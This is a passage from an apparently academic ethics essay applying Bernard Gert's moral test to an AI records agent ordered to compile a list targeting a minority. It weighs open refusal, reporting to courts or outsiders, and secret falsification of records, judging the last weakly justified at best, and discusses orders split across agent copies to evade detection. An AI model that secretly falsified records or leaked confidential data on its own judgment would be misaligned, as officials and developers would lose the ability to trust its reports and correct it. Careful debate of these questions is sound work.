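Reporting needs more safeguards. Like Gert's company scientist, an agent could object to the city first and go to outsiders only if the city persisted. It could also describe the decree without naming anyone it would affect. If the law lets the agent report to a court or a data protection authority, the agent may not break any rule by doing so. Without such a channel, impartial people could disagree about reporting. Some would worry about 11 mistaken reports for every right one, or about agents that send confidential information to whichever newspaper or foreign government they consider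 suitable.

Secret falsification is harder to judge, because Anna was justified in lying to the police about the neighbor in her attic. A human clerk who deliberately loses some of the minority's file cards seems justified for the same reason. If Anna and the clerk may act secretly and lie, we need to explain why it is more doubtful that the agent may.

Part of the answer is that the police can't tell from Anna's permission which of a thousand houses to search. But the city has only one records agent. If everyone knew that agents may falsify such a list, the police would know which list to distrust. They would check it against other sources or give the work to clerks, as they would after an open refusal. So a false list would protect few people whom an open refusal wouldn't, and everyone else would have less reason to trust the agent's other records.

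Anna's lie also concerns one man, whom she knows. Copies of the agent, however, keep records in many cities, and each would deceive officials whenever it thought it had received such an order. Reviewers would find these deceptions hard to detect, even when the agent was wrong about the order.

A critic could answer that the developer should not tell anyone about the exception. The police would then probably trust the false list, and many people might escape. Some impartial people might think that saving them is worth the trust that would be lost if the exception became known. Others would point out that a developer who is allowed to hide this exception may hide others, and that nobody outside the company could tell which ones served the public. Since both views seem reasonable, secret falsification is weakly justified at best.

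#### What open refusal doesn't prevent

If the agent refuses, officials can still compile the list from the records themselves. Suppose the city has 400,000 records and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one. Twenty clerks working 40 hours a week would take almost 17 weeks. In that time many families could leave, a court might suspend the decree, and some of the clerks might refuse too.

If the city can switch to another AI system that doesn't refuse, the first agent's refusal might delay it by only an afternoon and do almost nothing for the minority. The agent's developer still has a good reason to make it refuse, since a getaway driver can't justify his part in a robbery by pointing out that another driver was available. But anyone who mainly wants to protect the minority will need laws or agreements that also cover other developers.

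### Objections to using the test

Kolt and colleagues already complain that companies choose the principles for their models with too little public input. If developers also decide which laws their agents may break, their power seems to grow. Gert's test partly limits that power, because an exception that a company is unwilling to publish fails immediately. But a company can publish an exception without consulting anyone. For example, a company that sells software to hospitals might announce that it considers privacy law indefensible.

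The company shouldn't have the last word on that. People can defend privacy law without discounting anyone's suffering, so the law is at most disputed and the agent should follow it. A legislature can't have the last word on every law either, since it may have passed the decree against the minority itself. Independent courts and international human rights law could help identify the few laws that an agent should refuse to carry out. The company would still have considerable power, but making its agents always obey wouldn't remove that power, because the company would then have decided that they will compile the list.

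Another objection comes from Gert himself. He thinks that describing the moral system precisely is useful, but that offering one people could apply mechanically to find the correct solution is "not useful, but dangerous." An agent that goes through ten questions thousands of times an hour looks much like what he feared. He objects because some moral problems have no single correct solution, so the danger is smaller if an agent can classify a case as disputed and pass it to a person. Some danger remains, because busy officials may treat whatever the agent writes as the answer.

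Even a machine that judged well might not be the right one to decide which laws to break. Moor remarks that a robot could be competent to choose what someone eats for dinner, and the person could still reasonably prefer to choose. Many citizens may feel the same about lawbreaking. This is a strong reason to keep the list of exceptions short, but a weaker reason against open refusal, because people still decide what happens next.

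Impartial people also disagree about when breaking the law is justified. A developer can deal with much of this problem by allowing only strongly justified breaches. That standard is stricter than the one Gert sets for human beings, but the difference seems reasonable. A protester who breaks a disputed law takes one side at personal risk, while a widely used model would take the same side in thousands of places and suffer no penalty.

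Under this restriction, an agent would never take part in justified civil disobedience if even one informed, impartial person objected to it. It would also enforce harsh laws, such as Greenawalt's narrow wartime curfew, as long as an impartial person could defend them. Developers can avoid some of the worst cases by keeping their agents out of certain jobs, just as a person can choose not to become an executioner.

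An agent this obedient would still be very useful to a tyrant. It would schedule police shifts and keep the prisons' accounts, because the laws governing those tasks are defensible. In Baum's example, two countries fight a war for purely economic motives, and the war is unjust even though their autonomous weapons strictly follow international law and the rules of engagement.

A tyrant could also divide a wicked order into parts that look harmless. One office asks the records agent for a count of surnames, another asks which pupils avoid certain foods, and a third asks for addresses for a mailing. An agent that recognized the pattern should refuse, but if three copies of the agent each handled one request, none would have enough information to recognize it. Developers could monitor requests across offices, but a government that gained control of the monitoring system could use it to watch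 its own officials for signs of dissent.

Gert's test offers no good protection against a tyrant who controls the developer and orders it to remove the exception, because the agent will then compile the list. But the engineers who receive that order are responsible persons, so Gert's rules do bind them. Removing the exception significantly increases the probability that the police will detain the minority, so engineers who know what the list is for need a justification, and the decree can't provide one.
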